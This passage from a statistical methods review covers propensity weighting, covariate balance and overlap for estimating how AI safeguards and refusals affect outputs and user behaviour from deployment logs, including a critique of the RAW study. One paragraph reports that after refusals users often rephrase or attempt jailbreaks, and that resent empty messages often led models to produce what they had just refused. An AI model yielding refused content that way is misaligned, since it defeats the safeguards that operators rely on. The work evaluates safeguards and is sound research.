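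In the third method, the analyst draws a new treatment for each person at random, with the estimated propensity score as the probability, and takes the weights from the same scores. This is reliable only if the propensity model is right, which is what the balance check is supposed to help establish. (Some of the 22% may be genuine alarms, since a model that omits a squared term can leave a real difference behind.)

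Linden concludes that keeping the original weights is the most reliable of the three. In a deployment log, if the operator switched the safeguard on by account, the analyst would also have to shuffle whole accounts. Shuffling individual prompts would treat a thousand prompts from one user as a thousand independent cases and make the p-values too small.

### Sample size changes what the limits mean

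Linden (2026), in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests*, gives a form of the KS test statistic that makes the role of sample size clear. For groups of n₁ and n₀ observations, it is:

T = KS² × n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)

In large samples with no real difference, T exceeds about 1.84 only 5% of the time. If the log grows a hundredfold and the KS statistic stays the same, T also grows a hundredfold.

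The SMD varies by chance in a similar way. Filla, Schwender and Kuss (2022), in *Measuring covariate balance in weighted propensity score analyses by the weighted z-difference*, show that its variance under perfect balance is about 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. With weights, the effective sample sizes replace n₁ and n₀. For a continuous covariate and equal weights, the two formulas give these values:

| Prompts in each group | Range of 95% of SMDs under perfect balance | Smallest KS significant at 5% |
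|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.28 to 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | −0.09 to 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.003 to 0.003 | 0.002 |

With a million prompts in each group, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant. If harm rises from 1% to 20% over the range of a risk score, as in the invented log, a gap that small can bias the estimate by at most 0.04 points, which is trivial compared with a true ATE of −2.4. But for a safeguard against a very rare harm, 0.04 points could be larger than the effect itself. The p-value is the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot use it to judge whether the imbalance matters.

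Filla and colleagues propose a weighted z-difference, which divides the difference in means by its chance variation. This makes small studies of different sizes comparable, but it does not help with large logs, where a tiny SMD of 0.01 would give a z-difference of 7. The Markoulidakis tutorial prints a z-difference formula as the formula for the SMD, although its results are ordinary SMDs. Anyone who applied the printed formula with a limit of 0.1 would reject almost any log.

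In small samples, chance alone can push the absolute SMD above the 0.1 threshold. With 50 people in each group and perfect underlying balance, Filla and colleagues found an average absolute SMD of 0.17 with equal weights and more than 0.3 with inverse-probability weights. Austin found that, with 100 matched pairs of patients, SMDs between −0.234 and 0.234 were compatible with a correct propensity model.

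The problem grows with the number of covariates. Hripcsak, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Covariate Balance with Small Sample Sizes*, calculated the probability that at least one of J unrelated covariates exceeds the limit in a perfectly balanced study with N people in two equal groups:

probability = 1 − (2Φ(√N / 20) − 1)^J

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 250 people, five covariates are enough to reject about 90% of sound studies, while with 1,000 people it takes 20. A log with millions of rows can have the same problem if the part that matters most is small, such as a few hundred untreated prompts for attack code.

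Hripcsak and colleagues suggest rejecting a study only if an SMD is significantly greater than 0.1, after a correction for the number of covariates. With 1,000 people and 20 covariates, an SMD would have to reach nearly 0.3 before the study was rejected. Critics of significance tests for balance object that even an imbalance that arose by chance biases the estimate from that sample. Hripcsak and colleagues reply that a small study has a wide confidence interval, so the same bias is less likely to produce a false conclusion.

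If a wide interval justifies a looser limit, the narrow interval from a large log calls for a stricter one, but the proposed rule never goes below 0.1. Hripcsak and colleagues themselves ran a simulation with 20,000 people, no true effect and a confounder chosen to have an SMD of about 0.08. The ordinary 0.1 rule allowed a false positive in 57% of studies.

An auditor with a large log should therefore base the KS limit on the largest acceptable bias. In the invented log, a tenth of the ATE is 0.24 points. Harm varies by 19 points, so if risk is the only confounder, a KS statistic below about 0.013, an eighth of the usual limit, would guarantee a bias smaller than that.

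### Outcomes with a known effect of zero

When the true effect is unknown, medical researchers can partly check for bias with a negative control, an outcome that neither of two treatments should influence. Any estimated difference between the treatments on that outcome must come from bias or chance.

Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large-scale propensity score adjustment when sample size is small*, used 52 to 94 negative controls for each of six drug comparisons. They drew 20,000 patients from each of two databases, split them into simulated sites of 250 to 4,000 people, and adjusted for a very large set of covariates at each site. The highest SMD was above 0.1 in every analysis with sites of this size. But matching on the propensity score rarely left an expected error above 0.2 in the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is an error of about 22% in the estimated relative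 rate of an outcome.

The 0.1 rule thus rejected many analyses in which the adjustment had worked reasonably well, while the significance rule of Hripcsak and colleagues accepted some of them. At least one rejection was correct, because the comparison of the antidepressants nortriptyline and fluoxetine remained substantially biased in one database after adjustment.

Both teams tested only rules based on the SMD. The same design could show, on real data, whether the SMD or the KS statistic better predicts the spurious effects on negative controls. For a filter that looks only for cyberattacks, an auditor might use harmful medical advice as the negative control, provided the filter never blocks it by accident.

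## Studies that estimate effects from language-model logs

As of December 2026, no published study appears to weight deployment logs to estimate how a safeguard changes a model's outputs, or to report Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics for prompts. Of the two closest studies, Kireyev's *RAW* estimates how a refusal affects the user who receives it, and the other, on routers, uses a log with one response per query to learn which model should answer.

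### How RAW works

RAW stands for "Refusal Aversion in the Wild", and refusal aversion is users' tendency to leave after a refusal. Kireyev used two public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research demo where people could choose among many models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that served OpenAI's models. Together they supplied 354,127 conversations with 15 models. Kireyev analysed each model separately on each pool of traffic, which made 19 combinations. The main results are based on the 13 combinations with enough data for a precise estimate.

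A language model, gpt-5.4-mini, classified each first response as a refusal or not. When OpenAI's content filter rejected the request to that model, a second classifier, WildGuard, was used instead. The outcome is whether the user then sent another message, the third turn of the conversation. The covariates are 1,025 numbers that describe the user's first message. Of these, 1,024 form an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and the last is a moderation score for how risky the message looks. Kireyev kept only messages with a score above 0.01 because refusals occur in that range.

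The main estimator is a doubly robust one for the ATT:

average of Y − m0(X) over the refused conversations
− (sum of w × (Y − m0(X)) over the others) / (number of refused conversations)

Here m0(X) is the predicted chance that the user continues after an answer, and w = e(X) / (1 − e(X)) is the usual ATT weight. (The main text of *RAW* gives the ATE formula, but the worked example in the appendix uses the ATT version and reproduces the published figure.) Both models are boosted trees with cross-fitting, meaning that Kireyev split the data into five parts and made predictions for each part with models trained on the other four.

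The table gives the seven significant results and two others, in percentage points. The matching column compares each refused prompt with a similar prompt that got an answer, and the last column repeats the main analysis with WildGuard as the only judge.

| Model and traffic | Refusals | Main estimate (95% interval) | Matching on embedding and score | WildGuard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky | 884 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | −30.6 | −13.8 |
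| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023, risky | 5,943 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | −11.9 | −11.8 |
| Vicuna-33b | 600 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | −12.8 | −13.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024, risky | 2,311 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | −3.8 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o, general | 540 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | −8.0 | −5.4 |
| Vicuna-13b | 537 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o, risky | 1,952 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | −2.1 | −2.1 |
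| Llama-13b, no safety training | 1,226 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | +1.5 | −2.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky | 2,613 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | +7.0 | +8.9 |

Adjustment changed the estimates a great deal for some models. In the raw data for Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and not statistically significant. Refusals are concentrated among risky prompts, and the people who send those prompts leave more often whatever the response.

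The intervals are wide because the same people appear many times. In the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo data, 93% of conversations came from IP addresses with more than one conversation. If Kireyev had treated conversations as independent, ten of the 13 estimates would have been statistically significant, including the positive one for GPT-3.5-turbo. Grouping conversations by user made the standard error of the GPT-3.5-turbo estimate 6.55 times larger.

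Several other checks made little difference to the results. The refusal rate of the same GPT-4-Turbo version rose from 8.4% to 25.4% between November 2023 and March 2024, but adding the date to the covariates changed the estimate by only about 0.1 points. Short refusals had a larger negative effect than long ones (−16.6 versus −9.6 points), and both effects were significant.

### Is a refusal a coin flip?

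RAW depends on the randomness in how models write. When the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is above zero, the model picks each word at random according to its probability, so it can refuse a prompt one time and answer the same prompt the next. In the GPT-4-Turbo log, one request for a cartoon synopsis appears word for word in ten conversations. The model refused it in nine and complied in one.

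The argument that refusals are random is strong for identical prompts. Let r(p) be the chance that the model refuses the exact prompt p. If the model version, settings and any hidden instructions are the same, the random draw cannot depend on who the user is or how likely they are to continue. Refusal is then independent of both potential outcomes among conversations with the same r(p), even when r(p) is far from one half. Observational studies in medicine rarely have such a good reason to believe that treatment was random.

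The WildChat data mostly satisfy these conditions. Each set of conversations comes from a single model version, and at least 99.6% of them ran at temperature 1.0. LMSYS users could change the temperature, and the log does not record which value they chose. If people who experiment with the settings also tend to keep chatting, temperature is a hidden confounder.

For most harmful prompts, however, a model nearly always gives the same kind of response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had another model label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of prompts got more than one label in five attempts, depending on the model. If refusal were a fair coin flip, about 94% of prompts would have. Five attempts can miss rare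 variation, since a prompt with a 5% chance of a different response would get five identical labels 77% of the time, but a prompt whose responses vary that rarely also provides few comparisons in a log.

The variation was also concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. By that standard, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A method that relies on sampling therefore provides most of its evidence about borderline requests and little or none about prompts that a model always refuses, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.

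### Whether the embedding is close enough

Identical prompts are too rare for the main estimate, so RAW also compares similar prompts. For Vicuna-13b, even matching prompts with fairly similar embeddings produced only 61 pairs from 537 refusals. One pair matches a request to say "something bad" while cursing at neighbours with a request to say "something harmful" while destroying a house. The model may well refuse one of these requests more often than the other, and different kinds of people may send them.

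An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two prompts have almost the same embedding and are equally common. The model refuses the first 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Whether or not the model refuses, 60% of users who send the first prompt continue, as do 40% of those who send the second. Then 42% of refused users continue, compared with 58% of the others. An analyst who treats the prompts as the same would report an effect of −16 points, about as large as the biggest effect in *RAW*. Comparing refused users with others who sent the same prompt gives the correct answer of zero.

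Kireyev says the embedding might miss a feature of style that affects both refusal and continuation, or the signs of a jailbreak, which is an attempt to bypass the model's rules. Many embedding models also process only the first few hundred words of a text, so an instruction near the end of a long jailbreak prompt may not affect the embedding.

The best test in *RAW* restricts the comparison to nearly verbatim pairs, where the coin-flip argument is most convincing. Kireyev ran it on three sets of conversations. The effect for the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo was −11.7 points (−13.9 to −9.6), close to the main estimate. For the January 2024 version it was −3.3 (−7.2 to +0.6), about a third of the main estimate, and for GPT-3.5-turbo it was +4.1 (−0.6 to +8.9). The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat pairs as independent and most of the original matched pairs came from a single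 internet address. The test therefore supports a real effect for the November GPT-4-Turbo but is inconclusive for the other two models.

Even if refusals were random, the outcome measure would still be flawed, because a user who opens a new conversation to retry the same prompt counts as having left.

### Diagnostics without a balance table

Kireyev reports several diagnostics for each estimate, but not standardised mean differences or Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics. One diagnostic is the C-statistic of the propensity model, which ranges from 0.62 for Llama-13b to 0.95 for GPT-4.1-mini. High values mean that the prompt largely determines the response, so the weights must correct for large differences between the groups. The C-statistic describes the groups before weighting, so it can't show whether the weights balanced them.

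The effective sample size has a similar limitation. *RAW* reports it for the refused group, but under ATT weights every refused conversation has a weight of one, so the loss of precision from weighting occurs among the answered conversations.

The cartoon prompt is a reason to check balance. The model refused it nine times out of ten, so the one answered conversation should have a weight of about 9 to represent the nine refusals. The propensity model gave that conversation a score of 0.497, which corresponds to a weight of about 1. This is only one prompt, and ten draws only roughly estimate its true chance of refusal. The outcome model can also correct for wrong weights, but a table of weighted differences would show whether such errors cancel out over thousands of prompts.

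Kireyev also calculates Γ, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result. It is the factor by which the confounder would have to make the odds of refusal differ between matched prompts before the effect stopped being significant. Kireyev treats values of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 main combinations reach that level.

These values are less reassuring than they look. Two of the six, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, have no significant effect in the main analysis. Their high values come from a cruder comparison that matched prompts only on the moderation score. For Vicuna-13b, this matching paired a request for code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve. For GPT-4o-mini, it gave an effect of −13.1 points with a Γ of 4.94, but also matching on the embedding reduced the effect to −1.5 points. Confounding by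 prompt content evidently explained nearly all of a result that had seemed robust.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's errors can make a model's behaviour appear to vary when it doesn't. If a model always answers a certain prompt but the judge occasionally mistakes the answer for a refusal, the log will seem to contain both treated and untreated versions of that prompt. Larsen compared the judge's labels for pairs of responses that were identical character for character. The labels differed in 0.44% of pairs from a Llama model and 3.61% of pairs from a Qwen model.

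Small error rates matter because refusals are uncommon. The March 2023 GPT-4 data contain 884 labelled refusals among 21,400 conversations. If the judge wrongly labelled 1% of answers as refusals, those errors would account for about 200 of the 884. Errors unrelated to the outcome would pull the estimated effect towards zero, but errors related to it could bias the estimate in either direction. Partial refusals are the most likely source of related errors, since a user who gets a partial answer may behave differently from one who gets none.

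The two judges in *RAW* agreed on 89% of first responses. When Kireyev used WildGuard alone, six of the seven significant effects kept their sign and remained significant. The exception was Vicuna-13b, whose effect shrank from −7.1 to −1.8 points. The two judges disagreed most about GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, where WildGuard classed 82% of the labelled refusals as compliance.

Kireyev also deliberately relabelled conversations to see how much labelling error would cancel an effect. To cancel the effect for GPT-4o on risky traffic, 24.5% of the labelled refusals would have to be wrong, and all the users in those conversations would have to have left. WildGuard disagreed with 12.5% of the labels. The largest effects therefore seem fairly robust to judge errors, while the small ones depend on which judge the analyst chooses.

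### One refusal and a refusal policy

An auditor can't use these results to estimate the effect of a refusal policy on harmful output. The log in each analysis shows what happens when one model under one policy refuses or answers by chance, but it contains no second policy for comparison.

In a related distinction for chatbot experiments, Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, separate the effect of a conversational policy (the rules that govern how the chatbot responds throughout) from the effects of a single message and of the resulting conversation. In their example, researchers randomly assign people to an uncivil chatbot. A therapist calms it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it. The incivility each person experiences therefore depends partly on that person, even though the assignment is random. Similarly, the number of refusals a user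 gets depends on what they ask, even if the same policy applies to every user.

Suppose a developer changes the chance of refusing prompt p from r0(p) to r1(p) and the model's other answers stay the same. The change in the share of users who continue is:

average of (r1(p) − r0(p)) × (effect of a refusal on users who send p)

The November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo refused 16.3% of risky prompts, and each refusal lowered continuation by 13.4 points. Removing all those refusals would raise continuation in the risky pool by about 2.2 points.

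The change in the rate of harmful output has a different formula:

−average of (r1(p) − r0(p)) × h(p)

Here h(p) is the chance that an answer to prompt p is harmful. An auditor could estimate h(p) for borderline prompts from the times the model answered them, but not for prompts the model always refuses, because the log contains no answers to those. Training a model to refuse less will probably also change how it answers, so h(p) may change too.

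A policy's effect on outputs includes the model's later responses in a conversation, which an analysis of only the first response misses. After a refusal, 58% of the non-empty follow-up messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried a jailbreak or escalated in some other way. In the GPT-3.5-turbo data, 41% of the follow-ups were empty messages, which made the model respond again. In the conversations Kireyev spot-checked, the model then often produced what it had just refused.

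### Learning from a router's log

Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, study a problem closer to comparing two systems. Their router picks one model for each query to maximise accuracy minus λ times cost, where λ is how much the user cares about cost. An ordinary log records only the chosen model's response, so they use a doubly robust method, with the query's embedding as the covariates, to estimate what the other models would have scored. They then train the router on those estimates.

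The study simulated a deployment log using two benchmarks, RouterBench (11 models) and SPROUT (13 models), in which every model had answered every prompt. For each prompt, it kept one model's response and hid the rest. The table gives average utility on SPROUT with one type of embedding.

| Training method | λ = 0 | λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All models' responses visible | 86.0 | 67.0 |
| Accuracy and cost predicted with no correction | 66.9 | 54.1 |
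| Separate utility model for each language model | 83.3 | 63.2 |
| Doubly robust estimates, then prediction | 83.5 | 63.6 |
| Doubly robust estimates, router trained on them directly | 85.0 | 65.5 |

The best router came within 1.5 points of one trained on every response. Frauen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that accounting for biased assignment can substantially improve routing, but the table gives only weak support for using propensity scores. Most of the gain came from fitting a separate utility model for each language model, which uses no propensity scores. Replacing those predictions with doubly robust estimates added 0.2 points at λ = 0. Training the router directly on the estimates added more, but that gain came from a better way to make decisions rather than from correcting confounding better.

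The simulated assignment also breaks the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Tsiourvas and colleagues chose a model for each prompt with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the model's accuracy on that prompt. If answers are scored as right or wrong, a model was about 2.5 times as likely to be chosen when it got the prompt right as it would have been had it got the prompt wrong. Assignment therefore depended on the outcome itself, which an embedding of the prompt can't fully predict.

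If two models had true accuracies of 60% and 80% on some type of query, they would appear in such a log to have accuracies of about 79% and 91%. The better model still looks better, so a router can learn to choose it. But the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, and an auditor estimating the size of a safeguard's effect would get it badly wrong. Good routing decisions are therefore poor evidence that a method estimates effects accurately. Tsiourvas and colleagues report no balance checks that might have helped to show whether their method does both.

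In their survey, Frauen and colleagues leave open whether adjusting for the prompt and recorded context is enough to remove confounding from a router's log. RAW partly avoids this question because sampling adds some randomness even when the prompt is fixed. A router that always sends the same query to the same model lacks this randomness, as do many safeguards. For example, a filter with a fixed threshold always makes the same decision on the same input.

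### Other studies of logs and guardrails

Other researchers have reported only associations from similar logs. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined what users do after a model asks them a question that invites reflection. They matched each such question with an ordinary one from the same family of models and the same broad topic, using features from before the question, such as the length of the user's earlier message. In WildChat, the user's next message was about 11 words longer after the reflective questions. Because the matched conversations could still differ, they also adjusted for the same features in a regression, but still described the results as associations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise responses, also reports associations and states that differences in tasks and deployment confound its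 comparison of reasoning models with others.

A safeguard's effect on outputs is easier to measure when a researcher can run the same prompts with and without it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) did this with a filter that blocks prompts before they reach the model. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of 720 prompts from two sets of harmful requests, or 73.2%. With it, the model answered 17, or 2.4%. Refusals on 250 harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27. Because both conditions use the same prompts, the comparison needs no balance weighting. But the prompts come from benchmarks, and the filter may perform differently on an operator's real traffic.

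### A balance table for prompts

An auditor who weights a deployment log should publish a table that compares the treated and untreated prompts before and after weighting on at least these seven covariates. The last column shows whether the two public logs record each one.

| Covariate | Why it may confound | What to compare | Public logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Operators target certain subjects | Share of each topic, as a ratio for rare dangerous ones | Analyst can classify the text |
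| Language | A safeguard may cover only some languages | Share of each language | Both |
| Length | Long prompts include pasted documents and many jailbreaks | SMD and KS | Analyst can count |
| Moderation score | Riskier prompts attract safeguards and cause more harm | SMD, KS and ratios above several high thresholds | Both |
| Account age | Operators may watch new accounts more closely | SMD, KS and variance ratio | Neither |
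| Client, such as a website or app | Products differ in their safeguards and users | Share of each client | WildChat, partly |
| Time | Safeguards, users and attacks change | KS for the date, shares for the hour of day | WildChat only |

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes WildChat's metadata, which includes location, request headers and scrambled internet addresses. The headers give some information about the client, and the date an address first appears is a rough substitute for account age. LMSYS has much less metadata and no dates, so an analyst could fill in only about half of the table from it.

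The KS statistic works well for prompt length because it depends only on the order of the values, so it stays the same if the analyst switches from the number of words to its logarithm. The SMD may change a lot, because a few enormous pasted documents can dominate both the mean and the standard deviation. The KS statistic works less well for the hour of day, because its value depends on whether the analyst starts the day at midnight or at noon. Comparing the share of prompts in each block of hours is better.

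If the operator switched the safeguard on for everyone on one day, all the untreated prompts come before that day and all the treated ones come after it. The KS statistic for the prompts' dates is then 1, and no weights can reduce it, so the analyst has to assume that nothing else relevant changed at the same time.

Embeddings don't fit easily into such a table. An analyst could calculate a KS statistic for each of the 1,024 numbers in an embedding, but the largest would be high by chance alone. If the numbers were independent and both groups of 1,000 prompts came from the same distribution, it would typically be about 0.09, close to the usual limit of 0.1. The numbers also have no clear meaning individually, so an auditor could not tell which differences matter for harm. The results would be easier to interpret if the analyst sorted the prompts into a few dozen clusters of similar embeddings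 and compared the share of each group's prompts in each cluster.

The table should also include a variable that the weights did not use. In *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026), Linden checked such a variable, a medical risk score, in three groups of patients. The groups differed strongly on the score before weighting, and their curves nearly coincided afterwards. For prompts, a risk score from a second moderation model could serve the same purpose. The paper's tests can compare several groups at once, which would suit a log from a router with more than two models.

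*RAW* would be a good study to reanalyse first because Kireyev has released the refusal labels, moderation scores, embeddings and code, along with keys that link each conversation to its source. Another researcher could use them to recalculate the weights and check whether refused and answered prompts match on length, topic and date.

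## Prompts that always or never receive the safeguard

Weighting requires both treated and untreated prompts of every kind, and many safeguards rule this out by design. A filter typically gives each prompt a risk score and acts whenever the score is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, every prompt with a score of 0.9 gets the safeguard, and the log contains no similar untreated prompts for comparison. The analyst needs some dangerous prompts that did not receive the safeguard to see what it prevents, but the operator regards any such prompt as a fault in the filter.

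Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish between a gap in the population and a gap in the sample. In their example, all 15 people in one group received the treatment. The gap could be in the population, if nobody in that group could have gone untreated. It could also be only in the sample: if each person had a 1% chance of going untreated, all 15 would still receive the treatment 86% of the time. A larger sample would eventually include some untreated people in the second case, but never in the first. The existing data look the same either way, so the analyst has to find out how the operator decided when to switch the safeguard on.

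### What weighting does without overlap

This example uses the same invented log, with 8,000 ordinary and 2,000 risky prompts and a true ATE of −2.4 percentage points. A quarter of the ordinary prompts still get the safeguard, but the number of risky prompts without it now varies.

| Untreated risky prompts | Weight of each | Effective sample size, untreated group | Estimated ATE, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
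| 500 | 4 | 5,357 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | +1.6, −8.4 or −18.4 |
| 0 | None | 6,000 | +1.4 |

With two untreated risky prompts, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether those two responses were harmful. Each has a 20% chance of being harmful. If neither is, which happens 64% of the time, the safeguard appears to add 1.6 points of harm. If one is, the safeguard appears to remove 8.4 points, and if both are, it appears to remove 18.4. The estimated change in harm averages −2.4 points over many hypothetical logs, but no single log can produce an estimate near the truth.

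An untreated risky prompt would have a weight of 1/0, but the logs contain no such prompts, so software that rescales the weights within each group can return an estimate without any warning. The estimate is +1.4 because the untreated group contains only ordinary prompts. That group's effective sample size is 6,000 out of 6,000, the best possible value.

Analysts often cap the largest weights to make the estimate less variable. With two untreated risky prompts and a cap of 20, the average estimate would be about +1.3, so the cap brings back nearly all the confounding. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* reports that capping also biased the estimates in medical simulations, though it made them less variable.

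A hospital study, *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (2026), shows how much capping the weights can change an estimate in real data. It weighted the episodes in which doctors had ordered a blood test to represent all episodes. For one heart test, 626 episodes had an estimated probability of being tested below 1%, and doctors had ordered the test in only three of them. Weighting raised the estimated rate of positive results from 9.28% to 10.87%. Capping the most extreme 1% of weights at each end lowered it to 8.54%, below the unweighted figure.

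An outcome model doesn't solve the problem, because it has to use ordinary prompts to predict how often risky ones would cause harm without the safeguard. Suppose all untreated prompts score below 0.8, and their rate of harm rises steadily from 0% at a score of zero to 2% at 0.8. A straight line then predicts about 2.4% at a score of 0.95. If the true rate jumps to 20% once scores pass 0.8, the jump can't be detected from the untreated data.

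The propensity model can extrapolate too. In the example from Zivich and colleagues, two yes/no covariates define four groups, one of which has no untreated people. A logistic regression with no interaction between the covariates would estimate a 6% chance of going untreated in that group, although the true chance is 1% or zero. The weights would look moderate only because the model extrapolates to that group from the other three.

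### Trimming changes the question

The usual remedy is trimming, which drops observations with extreme propensity scores. Zhou and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb that keeps only observations with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the log with two untreated risky prompts, all risky prompts have a score of 0.999, so the rule drops them all. The estimate becomes −0.5 points, which is stable and correct for ordinary prompts, but an auditor who reported it as the effect on all traffic would understate the benefit by almost 80%.

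D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that trimming changes the quantity under study unless the effect is the same for everyone. They also prove a limit on how much data can survive:

share of prompts kept ≤ error rate of the best possible prediction of treatment / trimming limit

If a model can predict with 99% accuracy from the covariates which prompts got the safeguard, then trimming at propensity scores of 0.1 and 0.9 keeps at most 10% of the log. The remaining prompts are borderline ones, which the operator sometimes guarded and sometimes did not. Overlap weights also shift the estimate towards these prompts, but gradually rather than with a cutoff.

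An analyst can instead choose a question that can be answered from the log. Zivich and colleagues suggest comparing plans that never require an impossible treatment. If the operator guards every risky prompt, the analyst can't estimate the harm with no safeguard at all, but can estimate what would happen if the operator extended the safeguard to all ordinary prompts. In the example, the rate of harm would fall from 2.7% to 2.4%.

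The log also bounds the ATE. The unknown rate of harm among unguarded risky prompts must lie between 0% and 100%, so the ATE lies between −18.4 and +1.6 points. If the auditor assumes that the safeguard does not make risky prompts more harmful on average, the upper end falls to −0.4. The range is still wide, but it is entirely below zero, so under this assumption the safeguard reduces harm on average.

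### How much chance each kind of assignment contains

Whether weighting can work depends on what, besides the content of the prompt, decided whether the safeguard was active.

| What switches the safeguard on | Source of chance | Can weighting work? | Prompts the answer describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a fixed cut-off | Small accidents of wording near the cut-off | No | Those near the cut-off, by another method |
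| Account tier or approval | Who applies, and when | Rarely | Kinds of prompt and user found in both tiers |
| Region | Where the user happens to live | Only if region itself doesn't affect harm | Kinds of prompt common to both regions |
| Staged rollout | Which accounts come first | Yes, if the order is random or depends on recorded features | Traffic during the rollout |
| Server load or random sampling | Queues, or a random number | Yes | The whole log, if every prompt could have gone either way |

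Random sampling is the best case because the operator knows the propensity scores. Suppose a monitor reads 90% of prompts from new accounts and 10% of the rest, chosen at random. The analyst can calculate the weights exactly if the log records those percentages. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) warns that operators often fail to record such probabilities. The analyst then has to reconstruct a complicated function of many inputs, in which small differences in the inputs can produce very different probabilities. Operators can avoid this by logging the probability with each decision.

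Skips caused by server load are less random. If a monitor skips prompts when the servers are busy, it skips more of them at peak hours, when the users may be different. The analyst should therefore compare prompts from the same hour.

In a staged rollout, the comparison should include only dates on which some accounts had the safeguard and others did not. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies*, which compared two drugs for multiple sclerosis, tested the effect of adding patients who started one drug, natalizumab, before the other was available. With weighting, the results for relapses hardly changed, but the estimated difference in worsening disability became much smaller. With matching, the results for relapses changed instead. So if adding data from before the rollout leaves one estimate unchanged, an auditor still can't conclude that those data are harmless.

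If the operator applies the safeguard in one country and not another, region completely determines which prompts receive it. The analyst then has to leave region out of the weights and assume that, without the safeguard, prompts with the same language, topic and other recorded features would get equally harmful responses in both countries. This assumption is more plausible when the outcome is harmful text than when it is real misuse, which also depends on local criminals and laws.

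Account approval is even harder to handle. With Claude Mythos, for example, an applicant's identity and purpose probably predict both access and misuse. Adjusting for them reduces the overlap between accounts with and without access, but omitting them leaves confounding in the estimate.

Trained refusals are partly random because the model samples its words, but there is little randomness when the model is strict. Kireyev had to exclude Llama-2-13b-chat from the main results because it refused 68% of its risky prompts, nearly half of which had an estimated chance of refusal above 90%.

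### Richer descriptions of a prompt make overlap harder

The more an analyst knows about each prompt, the easier it is to believe that no confounder is missing. But the same details make it easier to predict which prompts got the safeguard. If the analyst records everything the filter reads, every propensity score is 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues study this tension under a condition called strict overlap, which most modern estimators need:

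η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η

Here η is a fixed margin, such as 0.1. The condition seems to concern individual prompts, but D'Amour and colleagues prove that it also limits how much the two groups can differ as a whole. If half the prompts are treated and the p covariates are independent and measured in standard deviations, then before any weighting:

average difference in means ≤ √(1 / (η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

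With a margin of 0.1 and 20 covariates, the average difference between the groups can be as large as 0.60 standard deviations. With 1,024 covariates, the length of the embeddings in *RAW*, it can be no larger than 0.083, so the groups would have to be nearly balanced before any weighting. The bound is looser for real embeddings because their numbers are correlated, and it grows with the correlation.

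Small differences in many numbers can add up to a large difference between the groups. Suppose the 1,024 numbers are independent and normally distributed, and the group means differ by 0.09 standard deviations on each. Without weights, each number is below the SMD limit of 0.1 and has a KS statistic of about 0.04. But a model that uses all of them can correctly classify about 92% of prompts as treated or untreated, and fewer than a quarter of prompts have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

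When some prompts always or never receive the safeguard, an analyst can describe each prompt with fewer covariates. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* recommends this for medical records, where researchers may have thousands of candidate covariates. It is difficult to discard the covariates that predict only whether a prompt receives the safeguard while keeping those that also predict harm.

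*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) offers a way to estimate the effect of an attribute of a text, such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply. Politeness is part of the text, so the full text predicts it perfectly and overlap seems to fail. But much of what makes an email polite is unrelated to its topic or anything else that affects the reply, so the analyst doesn't need to adjust for it.

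The method first trains a language model to predict the outcome from an email's text, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were not. These two predictions replace the whole text as covariates. The analyst then estimates the propensity score from the two predictions and calculates a doubly robust estimate of the effect on the treated emails.

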